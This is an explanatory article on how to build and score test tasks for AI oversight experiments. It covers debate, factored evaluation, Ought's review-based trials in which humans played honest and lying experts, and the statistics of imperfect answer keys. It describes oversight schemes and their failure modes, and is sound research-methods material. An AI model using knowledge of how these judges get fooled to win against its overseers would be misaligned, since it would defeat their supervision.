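# Product choices, factual claims and forecasts as test tasks for decomposition experiments

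## What a decomposition experiment needs from its answer key

A decomposition experiment tests whether people or AI models can answer a hard question by splitting it into small parts and giving each part to a worker who sees little else. Some of these experiments instead split the job of checking someone else's answer. Interest in them comes mostly from AI safety research, where several proposals for supervising powerful systems assume that such splitting works. The early experiments used mainly human participants because the language models of the time could not do the work.

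Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, ran many decomposition experiments. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy can delegate in the same way, and so on down the tree. Nobody has settled which questions the whole tree could answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) still treats as open how far splitting a hard research question yields parts that people can judge more easily than the whole.

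### Splitting the answer, splitting the check, and debate

Factored generation splits up the work of producing an answer, while factored evaluation splits up the work of choosing between existing answers.

Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of someone with glasses who is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because of the risk of complications, and another advises in favour because over ten years it saves more money and time than it takes. The patient cannot tell which expert to believe. But if the patient asks what factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and again gets two answers, they can read the posts and reward the more faithful summary. After a few such verdicts, the patient can judge between two lists of factors worth considering, then between two comparisons of glasses and surgery on those factors,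 and finally between the recommendations for and against surgery.

Debate is closely related to decomposition. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

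Debate and factored evaluation are both oversight schemes, procedures by which a weaker judge supervises stronger experts or models. In both, the judge sits between two experts, but the schemes differ in how much of the tree they visit. A debate follows one line of argument to its end, on the theory that this line can stand in for the rest because good debaters avoid lines they would lose. Factored evaluation, as Ought first ran it, let judges open a new branch with every question they asked. Researchers have not yet settled the theory of either scheme. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that researchers had proved debate protocols correct for certain limited classes of problems, but that it remained doubtful whether debate could be used to break down highly complex problems.

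### The missing source of truth

All these schemes are meant for questions nobody knows the answer to. But testing a scheme requires an answer key, the answers the experimenter treats as correct when scoring (many papers call this ground truth). Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe this conflict in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). If developers had an independent source of truth, they would train models on it directly instead of using debate, but without one, no one can measure whether debate reached the right answer. Irving and Askell propose starting in domains where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, and counting a success whenever the winning side argued for the correct answer.

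Seven years later, researchers still use the same workaround. Bowkis and colleagues write that most of the research they propose needs a stand-in task with a known answer. They suggest using either tasks that a domain expert finds easy to judge and a layperson finds hard, or research results completed after a model's training cutoff. The expert-and-layperson design is called sandwiching. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, a non-expert supervises a model with the help of some scheme, and the experimenter compares the result with what expert supervision would achieve. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) limited themselves to programming problems and abstract puzzles, where correctness is easiest to measure. Most of the other benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or had unreliable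 labels. They leave transfer to fuzzier questions as a hypothesis.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing without an answer key. It accepts an answer as correct if no rival model can point to a specific error in it that survives a check. This suits mathematics, where a single counterexample refutes a proof, and the paper says the method fits best where wrong answers contain errors that a checker can see locally. The method suits factual claims, product choices and forecasts badly. When an event forecast at 70% doesn't happen, the forecast contains no faulty line for a critic to point to, and a recommended appliance can suit its buyer poorly even if every sentence of the recommendation was true.

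*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. That assumption is fine in a proof, but an experiment built on it could never show that the judge had made a mistake.

### Where the key comes from

The answer key for a forecast comes from later events. Once the central bank has met, anyone can look up whether it cut its rate, and neither the experimenter nor the experts determine the answer. But the experimenter has to wait for the outcome. Ought's talk warns that the outcomes of decisions can take many years to appear and may be hard to interpret even then. Each outcome is also a single draw, so a forecaster who correctly gave an event a 70% chance will score poorly if it doesn't happen.

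An expert panel can provide an answer key immediately, and most fact-checked claims rest on something like an expert panel. Irving and Askell suggest choosing questions on which the two debaters, or their field at large, already agree. They call the result approximate truth and consider it good enough for informative experiments. The approximation can be rough. One of their trial debates was about how fast quantum computers can solve boolean satisfiability, a standard problem in logic. No one has proved the answer, so the key was a mixture of mathematical knowledge and informed opinion. All the judges picked the honest debater, so they agreed with the experts about what is probably true.

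For a product choice, the answer key depends partly on the chooser's preferences. Which dishwasher is right for a household depends on how much the household minds noise, and no panel knows that. Asking the household does not fully solve the problem, since it may first answer without knowing what is available. An experimenter would like to have the answer the chooser would give with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, but nobody can observe it. For simplicity, Ought postponed preference questions and started with texts about which there are right and wrong answers.

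A partial key sometimes helps. Irving and Askell point to a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés under randomly assigned White-sounding and African American-sounding names. No one knows which applicants deserved a call back, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference. Similarly, a buyer's decision should not change when the experimenter reverses the order of the two dishwashers, and the experimenter can score that without knowing which machine is better.

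### Nine requirements, applied to three items

Irving and Askell list nine requirements for the task in a debate experiment, and these need little change for factored evaluation. The table applies them to three invented items: the claim that crime in a city has doubled since 2015, the choice between two dishwashers for a particular family, and a March forecast of whether the central bank will cut its rate by the end of June.

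| Requirement | Claim about crime | Choice of dishwasher | Forecast of a rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. True answer known | From fact-checkers, who may differ | Partly: tests cover noise and cost, the family knows its tastes | Only in July, but then beyond dispute |
| 2. False answer plausible | Yes, if different crime statistics diverge | Yes, if the machines are close | Yes, unless nearly everyone expects the same decision |
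| 3. Experts know more than the judge | Yes, they have the full statistics | About machines yes, about the family no | About the economy yes, about the outcome no |
| 4. Full argument too long for the format | Fails if one official table settles it | Holds, with many features to weigh | Holds, since no argument settles it |
| 5. Judge can check some facts | Figures and quotations | Prices and measurements | Past decisions and published data |
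| 6. No "tells" that betray a liar | Written transcripts help | Written transcripts help | Same, plus hints of hindsight if the event is past |
| 7. Enough items | Fact-checkers' archives | Hard: each family needs its own key | Many questions, but each takes time to come due |
| 8. Tests a known bias (optional) | Party loyalty | Brand loyalty | Overconfidence |
| 9. Realistic (ideally) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

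Product choices, factual claims and forecasts are all realistic tasks, whereas artificial tasks often fail on realism. Irving and Askell had built a prototype in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the judge may see one pixel from each debater. It provides an endless supply of items with a perfect answer key, but it doesn't resemble anything people would ask an AI system to do.

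The first four rows cause the difficulty. Requirements 1 and 2 are hard to meet together, because when a question has a secure answer, the wrong answer tends to sound silly. This problem is worst for products. If a bad recommendation between two dishwashers sounds convincing, professional testers probably can't separate them either. Requirement 4 rules out many factual claims. If an expert can settle a claim by quoting one official figure, the experiment only tests whether the judge can read that figure, so the useful claims are those where people dispute which figures count.

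Requirement 3 causes a problem for forecasts. In the usual design, the experimenter tells one expert to be honest and the other to lie, but nobody can give that instruction in March, because nobody knows the truth yet. The experimenter can instead assign one expert to argue that there will be a cut and the other to argue that there won't, then find out in July which side was correct. Alternatively, the experimenter can use past events and hide the outcome from the judge.

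The wording of the question matters as much as anything on the list. In an earlier trial debate, on whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal, even the layperson who watched the exchange mistook the liar for the honest debater. The layperson had misread the question, and the honest debater never found out. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate. If a judge takes "crime has doubled" to mean violent crime and a fact-checker counted all reported offences, they will disagree for a reason unrelated to the scheme under test.

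Good liars are also scarce, because experts in most fields have practice only in telling the truth. The experiment is meant to test whether honesty wins when both sides play as well as they can, so an honest side that beats a clumsy liar makes the scheme look better than it is. Irving and Askell name this kind of false reassurance as their main worry about the research programme.

### Turning verdicts into a score

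Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the key. A judge who rules on 20 claims and agrees with the key on 15 has an accuracy of 75%.

Accuracy is misleading when most items in the answer key have the same verdict. If 16 of the 20 claims are true, a judge who always says "true" scores 80% and beats the careful judge. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead, because judges who hear only from the author of an answer tend to approve it. For each possible verdict, F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of items given that verdict that deserved it, and the share of items deserving that verdict that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all verdicts. The judge who always says "true" gets 0.89 for "true" and 0 for "false", so the macro-F1 is 0.44.

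Forecasters state probabilities, and for these the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to three events and only the first happens, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is their mean, 0.18. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, and perfect forecasts would score 0.

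The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, is due to chance. For an event with a true probability of 0.7 it is 0.21, and no scheme can achieve a lower expected score on that question without information that changes the probability. The same score works for claims if the judge gives a probability that the claim is true.

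### What Ought's first experiments cost

Ought met most of these difficulties in practice. By July 2018 it had tried splitting questions only in informal trials with one user at a time. In a related project, it had asked participants how likely it was that political statements and rough numerical estimates were true. It decided to pause that line of work, partly because lessons from stand-in tasks, such as judging statements from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, might not apply to the setting it cared about.

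Ought's first experiments with several people, in late 2018, used factored generation to answer reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. These questions come with an answer key. Over two months, groups of seven to ten participants met for seven one-hour sessions, all but one of them on SAT questions. In most sessions, a participant had 90 seconds for each piece of work. The sessions took about 50 participant-hours, including some discussion, and the groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. A question that takes one reader 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up. At that rate, a hundred scored answers would take at least 100 to 200 hours, compared with roughly 8 to 17 hours for one reader working alone.

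In a parallel experiment, strangers took turns working on programming and mathematics puzzles, with ten minutes each. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles in about 47 hours and produced four solutions. Ought could not say how many failures were due to the splitting, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. An experimenter can use an answer key to identify wrong answers, but to find out why they are wrong, also needs to know how the same people do on the same questions without the scheme.

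In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, partly because splitting up any interesting task had required enormous trees of subtasks. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and where experts can already produce good answers, it seemed wasteful to rebuild those answers from small pieces. Another reason was that a method for ranking answers gives an AI model something to optimise in training, whereas a demonstration only shows it one way to behave.

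The new task used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one gave an honest answer while the other gave a plausible false one, so the roles the experimenters assigned determined the answer key. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. A new judge then received each question with two new rival answers and faced the same task one level down. Experts could lie about anything except quotations and their positions in the text. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking more questions.

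The trees of subquestions also grew large here. In what Ought calls an extreme example, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and nobody reached a verdict on the original question. The answer key applies only to that verdict, so the work produced no scored answer. In other trees, one participant who misread a passage could make the dishonest expert win, so Ought began to look at giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. That multiplies the work at every node. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably even on album reviews.

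Its solution to the size of the trees was to have the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which makes factored evaluation very similar to debate. It also planned to start again with single-layer trees. Its next published experiment, on claims about film reviews, showed each participant only one step of a short argument.

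## Ought's test of claims about film reviews

Ought published the film-review experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. As in the album-review trials, the judges could not read the text behind the claims. But this time the experts wrote out each argument in full beforehand, and the judges only rated its steps, without questioning the experts. The trees therefore could not keep growing, and Ought could now score dozens of verdicts.

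### How the experts built a claim tree

An expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The answer key was this one person's rating. The conditions for such a key were close to ideal, since the text was short and the expert could avoid claims that seemed doubtful.

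The same expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by giving subclaims to support it and quotes to support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, rebutted each step using only quotes from the review, such as a passage showing that the first expert had taken a line out of context.

Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, the judge saw only the claim. At depth 1, the judge also saw about 200 characters of quotes for the claim and 200 against it, taken from a review that could be as long as 5,000 characters. Depth 2 added subclaims between the quotes and the root claim. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps on average, one for each subclaim and one from the subclaims to the root claim.

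In Ought's test, a judge saw only one step, whereas a debate judge usually reads the whole exchange before ruling. The judge rated that step from 0% to 100%. On the lower steps of a depth-2 tree, the rating was how likely the subclaim was, given the quotes. On the top step, it was how likely the root claim was, assuming that all the subclaims were true.

Ought could not fully separate the steps because it had too few participants to give everyone a fresh tree each time. Many participants rated several steps of the same tree. Ought asked them whether they had seen too much and dropped the ratings of those who said yes.

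### From ratings to a verdict

At least four people rated each step. To turn their ratings into a verdict on the root claim, Ought used two settings, a percentile and a threshold. The percentile picks one value to represent all the ratings of a step. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 1st is very close to the lowest rating anyone gave. A step passes if this value is above the threshold, and the claim passes only if every step does. If $Q_q(s)$ is the $q$-th percentile of the ratings for step $s$, and $t$ is the threshold, the rule is:

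$$\text{accept the claim} \iff \min_{s} Q_q(s) > t$$

Ought calls this weakest-link semantics. The reasoning is that if a root claim is false, its tree must contain a false subclaim or a bad inference, so judges who rate every step accurately should find the fault. But each extra step adds another chance that a true claim will fail.

Here is an invented tree with two subclaims and four ratings per step, all in percent. Four ratings sorted from lowest to highest have three gaps between them, so the 25th percentile lies three quarters of the way across the first gap. For the first row, that is 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 67.5.

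| Step | Ratings | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaim A, given its quotes | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60.3 | 67.5 | 75 |
| Subclaim B, given its quotes | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 30.6 | 45 | 60 |
| Root claim, given A and B | 55, 65, 80, 95 | 55.3 | 62.5 | 72.5 |

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, subclaim B scores 45 and the whole claim fails, even though the average rating of that step is 60. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23, the same judges' opinions give a lowest value of 30.6 in the column, and the claim passes.

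### Results by depth

Ought collected 2,722 judgments: 826 on bare claims, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. It built 51 trees and restricted its main analysis to the 49 with at least four ratings for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones.

Participants could not tell true claims from false ones by reading the claims alone. Their median rating was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they guessed right on 20 of the 51 trees, which is consistent with chance. So the experts had written false claims that sounded as plausible as the true ones, which was one of Irving and Askell's requirements.

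Ought scored the verdicts by accuracy, precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) and recall (the share of true claims that are accepted). F1 combines precision and recall. Ought cared most about precision, because in a system meant to supervise experts, accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. For each depth, it searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. The columns for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees.

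| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

At depth 2 the scheme accepted only 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its verdicts were correct on 34 of the 49 trees. Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have been correct on 25.

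Comparing depth 0 with depth 1 tests whether quotes help a judge, and they seem to. But a depth-1 argument has only one step, so testing whether splitting works requires comparing depth 1 with depth 2. Ought says its results don't show whether those two differ significantly. Depth 1 had 33 correct out of 51, and depth 2 had 34 out of 49. Depth 2 also took about 32 judgments per tree, compared with 7 at depth 1. Judges of its top steps could read up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges had 200 characters of supporting quotes. Some of the extra characters were template text, but any advantage from them went to depth 2.

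The experiment also had no group of judges who saw a whole depth-2 tree at once, so it cannot show whether hiding the other steps from each judge reduced accuracy, or by how much.

### Why the settings matter so much

Judges who saw the same step with the same evidence often disagreed widely about it, although Ought had expected that combining several ratings would smooth out occasional slips. The judges also tended to believe the claims, giving most steps a mean rating above 50%, including steps whose claims the experts had written to be false. The experts thought their false claims were more obviously false than the judges did.

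This leaning explains why a low percentile did well. The average rating would let many false claims through, whereas a low percentile gives weight to the few judges who noticed a problem. At the 1st percentile, a single sceptic nearly has a veto, because a claim passes only if hardly any of its 32 or so ratings fall below 23%. Some steps had exactly four ratings and others had more, so the number of potential vetoes varied for reasons unrelated to the argument.

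Other settings give quite different results on the same depth-2 ratings. Four of the rows below are Ought's own figures. The row with the 25th percentile and a 25% threshold follows from Ought's count of trees whose weakest step fell below 25% at that percentile. Nine of those trees had false root claims and one had a true root claim.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
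| 1st | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 25% | 59% | 96% | 65% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The supervisors in the rows with 67% and 65% accuracy behave very differently. One rejects most true claims and almost never accepts a false one, while the other accepts nearly every true claim but also 16 of the 25 false ones. Anyone using the scheme would need to know in advance which kind of supervisor they were getting.

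Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which affects how much confidence the headline accuracy deserves. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but decided that the new setup differed too much for a useful comparison. For 34 correct verdicts out of 49, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 55% to 80%, and its lower end is just above the 51% accuracy that comes from rejecting everything. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy was 59%, with an interval from about 45% to 72%, which includes the 51% baseline.

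Even the wide interval from 55% to 80% is too narrow. The calculation assumes that Ought fixed the rule before trying it on 49 new trees, but Ought picked the rule because it did well on these trees. Picking a rule this way can inflate its precision. At depth 0, where judges had no evidence, the search still found settings with 100% precision. An experimenter can avoid this by fitting the settings on half the trees and scoring only the other half. That would have left about 25 trees to score, and if 17 were correct, the interval would run from 48% to 83%.

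The interval is also calculated as if the trees were independent draws from a larger set of claims. But the same participants rated many of the trees, so one unusually credulous judge could affect several verdicts. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote the claims and the trees, and they were told to pick claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Ought concludes that its results probably don't apply to a broad set of claims, though it adds that performance was too ambiguous to suggest the staff had chosen an unusually easy set.

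### Errors in the scheme and errors in the key

The interval takes the answer key for granted too, and Ought's own error analysis gives reasons to doubt the key. For this analysis it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false positives, where the scheme accepted a claim that the expert had called false, and twelve false negatives, where it rejected a claim that the expert had called true. (The published precision for these settings implies eight false positives. With nine, the accuracy is 57% instead of 59%.)

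In eight of the nine false positives, judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence. Ought gives a simplified example about a film banned in China. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges did not notice that no subclaim connected the excitement to the political statement. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no sentence in the review showed what the argument lacked.

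Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and one of the characters was a college graduate, but the evidence for their age was scattered across the review and hard to fit into a short quote. In the general pattern Ought describes, a false claim looks more than 60% likely given only the quote, but is less than 10% likely given the whole text.

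Both examples are failures of the scheme as Ought ran it, though they may not be failures of decomposition itself. Ought thought it would have helped in both cases to let the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, backed by quotes, but it had not tried this. It also judged that the steps were too complex in eight of the nine false positives, which would call for larger trees with easier steps.

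Mistakes in how the experts had built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false negatives, the cases in which a true claim failed. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review conveyed its approval of a film through a long description of the small humiliations its heroine puts up with before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole was positive, but no single sentence in it said much about the quality of the film. Ought expected deeper trees to cope better with such material. They might also do worse, because a judge who sees the text in pieces loses an impression that depends on the whole paragraph.

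In the remaining eight of the 21 apparent errors, the answer in the key was open to question, even though an expert had read the entire review and put the probability of being right at 90% or more. Ought decided on a second look that the root claim was not necessarily false in three of the nine false positives, and the truth of the root claim was ambiguous in five of the twelve false negatives.

It would be wrong to excuse all eight errors, because the ambiguous root claim is the only cause Ought lists for just two of the trees. All three doubtful false positives also appear among the trees with overlooked gaps and overly complex steps, so the judges made mistakes there whatever the right answer was. Three of the five doubtful false negatives also have other listed causes.

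Removing the eight trees would raise the accuracy from 28 of 49 to 28 of 41, or 68%. But Ought reports this check only for verdicts that disagreed with the key. Some of the 28 agreements may also rest on doubtful claims, and looking for bad keys only among the errors will always make the scheme look better. A fair correction needs an estimate of the key error rate across all the items, which Ought could have obtained by having a second expert read each review and rate the root claim without seeing the first rating. Ought recommends a similar check for future experiments, with several people reviewing each root claim before anyone builds a tree.

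### The missing follow-up

In the report, Ought proposed many improvements for a next round, including fixing the settings in advance, writing the claims separately from the trees and perhaps starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Over time, it hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth and to move from one-page reviews to claims about whole collections of books.

Owain Evans, who had worked on the experiment, announced the results on the web forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). The only comment under the post came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a great deal about AI safety, and nobody replied to it there. Dai asked whether this was Ought's final update on its decomposition experiments, because the results did not seem very conclusive and he could not find any of the further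 experiments Ought had talked about. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes that depend on decomposition.

Ought's explanation is scattered across other publications. In an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought wrote that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, a software tool for forecasters. The experiments were therefore over before the report with its list of improvements came out. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) still counted factored evaluation and debate among the "yet unproven approaches" that machine learning would probably need to exceed human performance at forecasting.

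Ought gave its fullest explanation in August 2022, when it answered questions on the same forum, including why it was building a product, by then a research assistant, instead of working directly on alignment. Ought replied that having users gave it a way to choose tasks. In its early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. It had considered essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasting questions. When an experiment failed, Ought found it hard to tell whether the mechanism did not work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task, and Ought doubted that they would hold up in real use.

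This explains why the film-review experiment had no successor, but it doesn't answer Dai's question about whether the alignment schemes are viable. Ought had not given up on splitting work into parts. It described Elicit as an implementation of the same idea, and it named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in continuing the research.

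## How expert disagreement limits measurable accuracy

Ought required experts to be at least 90% sure of their answers for its film-review claims. If experts who are 90% sure are wrong one time in ten, up to a tenth of such an answer key is wrong, and even a judge who made no mistakes would be marked wrong on those claims.

### The arithmetic of a faulty key

Suppose every item has a true yes-or-no answer. A scheme finds it with probability $a$, and the key is wrong with probability $e$, the key error rate. Suppose also that the key's errors are independent of the scheme's. The verdict then matches the key when both are right and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Measured accuracy is therefore:

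$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A perfect scheme has $a = 1$ and scores only $1-e$. For two schemes with true accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the measured gap is:

$$m_1 - m_2 = (1-2e)(a_1 - a_2)$$

With $e = 0.1$, a scheme with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. One with a true accuracy of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, so the measured gap is eight points instead of ten. The table gives the scores of the same two schemes under better and worse keys. Its second column shows how often two independent experts would agree if each made errors at the rate $e$.

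| Key error rate | Agreement of two experts | Perfect scheme scores | 90% scheme scores | 80% scheme scores | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 5% | 90.5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 9 points |
| 10% | 82% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 20% | 68% | 80% | 74% | 68% | 6 points |
| 30% | 58% | 70% | 66% | 62% | 4 points |

The better scheme stays ahead in every row. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related result for tasks with any number of possible answers. If errors in the key depend only on the true answer, and the correct label is still the most common one for each true answer, then no classifier can score above $1-e$ on average, and a perfect one reaches that limit. So a faulty key can still show which scheme is better, although detecting the smaller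 gap takes more items.

An experimenter who knows $e$ can recover the true accuracy with $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. For a measured 74% and $e = 0.1$, this gives 0.64/0.8, or 80%. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.8, so the corrected figure is less precise than the measured one.

Sometimes the answer key is accurate enough that this limit can be ignored. *TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when someone on the telephone has finished speaking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right. Its best model scored 86.13%, so errors in the key explain little of the shortfall.

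### Estimating the key error rate

If two experts answer the same items independently, and each is wrong with probability $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Agreement on 82% of items gives √0.64 = 0.8, so $e = 0.1$. The experimenter can estimate $e$ by getting a second opinion on a sample of the items, without an answer key.

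The estimated error rate is too low if the experts tend to make the same mistakes, because a shared mistake counts as agreement. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, agreement rises to $1 - 2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for AI models that judge which of two responses is better. Three leading models from different companies were right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Two judges with those figures would agree on about 93.5% of items. If their errors were independent, that much agreement would imply an error rate of 3.4%, less than half the real rate of 8%.

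*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar pattern. All nine of its AI judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the set. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Both studies concern language models, but human experts can also agree on a wrong answer, for example when two economists learned from the same textbook or two fact-checkers rely on the same misreported statistic.

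Another approach is to test the person who checks the answer key. In an audit of image labels, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gave a human annotator 30 control items with known answers. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If a checker like this flags 10% of a key, the real error rate is about 0.10/0.71, or 14%. Thirty controls are too few for a precise correction, but they show that the real error rate is higher than the flagged rate.

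### Agreement beyond chance

Published studies usually report agreement in a form that allows for luck. Two people who each call 90% of claims true at random, without reading them, will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, as often as the two careful experts above. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $A$ with the agreement $C$ expected by chance, given how often each person uses each verdict:

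$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

The two random raters get a kappa of 0. For the two experts with $e = 0.1$, kappa depends on the share of claims that are true. If half the claims are true, each expert calls half of them true, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64. If 90% of the claims are true, each expert calls 82% of them true. Chance agreement is then 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.705, and kappa drops to 0.39 even though the experts are as accurate as before.

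Kappa therefore can't stand in for an error rate, and comparing it across sets with different mixes of answers is risky. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026) had three people rate search results for engineering documents. Two pairs of raters agreed on 76.7% and 77.2% of items, yet their kappas were 0.51 and 0.36. For yes-or-no items with an even split of true answers, kappa equals $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate, so the key multiplies the gap between schemes by the square root of kappa.

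Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can weight a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 4 and 5. A negative value means the raters disagree more than expected by chance.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had just two graders. If every case had two graders and they made errors independently, each physician would be wrong on about 13% of cases, and an answer key based on one physician's verdicts would shrink measured differences in accuracy by about a quarter. Borgohain and Mariathas also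 cite earlier studies in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time overall and 48% of the time on borderline cases of abnormal cells. In field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), three lexicographers chose which dictionary sense a word had in a given sentence. Their agreement, measured with a multi-rater version of kappa, was 0.537. A panel of models had flagged these items as suspicious, so agreement on ordinary sentences is presumably higher.

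### When the scheme repeats the experts' mistakes

All these calculations assumed that the scheme and the key go wrong independently. Suppose instead that a scheme simply copies the expert who wrote the key. If the expert is wrong on 10% of items, so is the scheme, but it scores 100%. A scheme that finds the truth every time scores 90%. In general, if $b$ is the share of items on which both the scheme and the key are wrong, then:

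$$m = a - e + 2b$$

For a given true accuracy, each extra percentage point of error shared with the answer key adds two points to the score. The risk of an inflated score is greatest when the judges consult the same sources as the experts who wrote the key, or when the same model helps produce both the answers and the key.

Test labels made with a model's help can inflate measured accuracy. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising discarded data-centre hardware in photographs, classifiers trained on model-assigned labels averaged 71.0% on test labels made by a model and 64.4% on test labels made by people. The gap can be larger for a single category. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that GPT-4 had suggested for interview quotes, and the researchers then scored GPT-4 against the reviewed labels. For one label, GPT-4's F1 was 0.28 against the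 key people made unassisted and 0.82 against the assisted key. An expert who edits a model's draft verdict is therefore a poor source of answers for testing that model.

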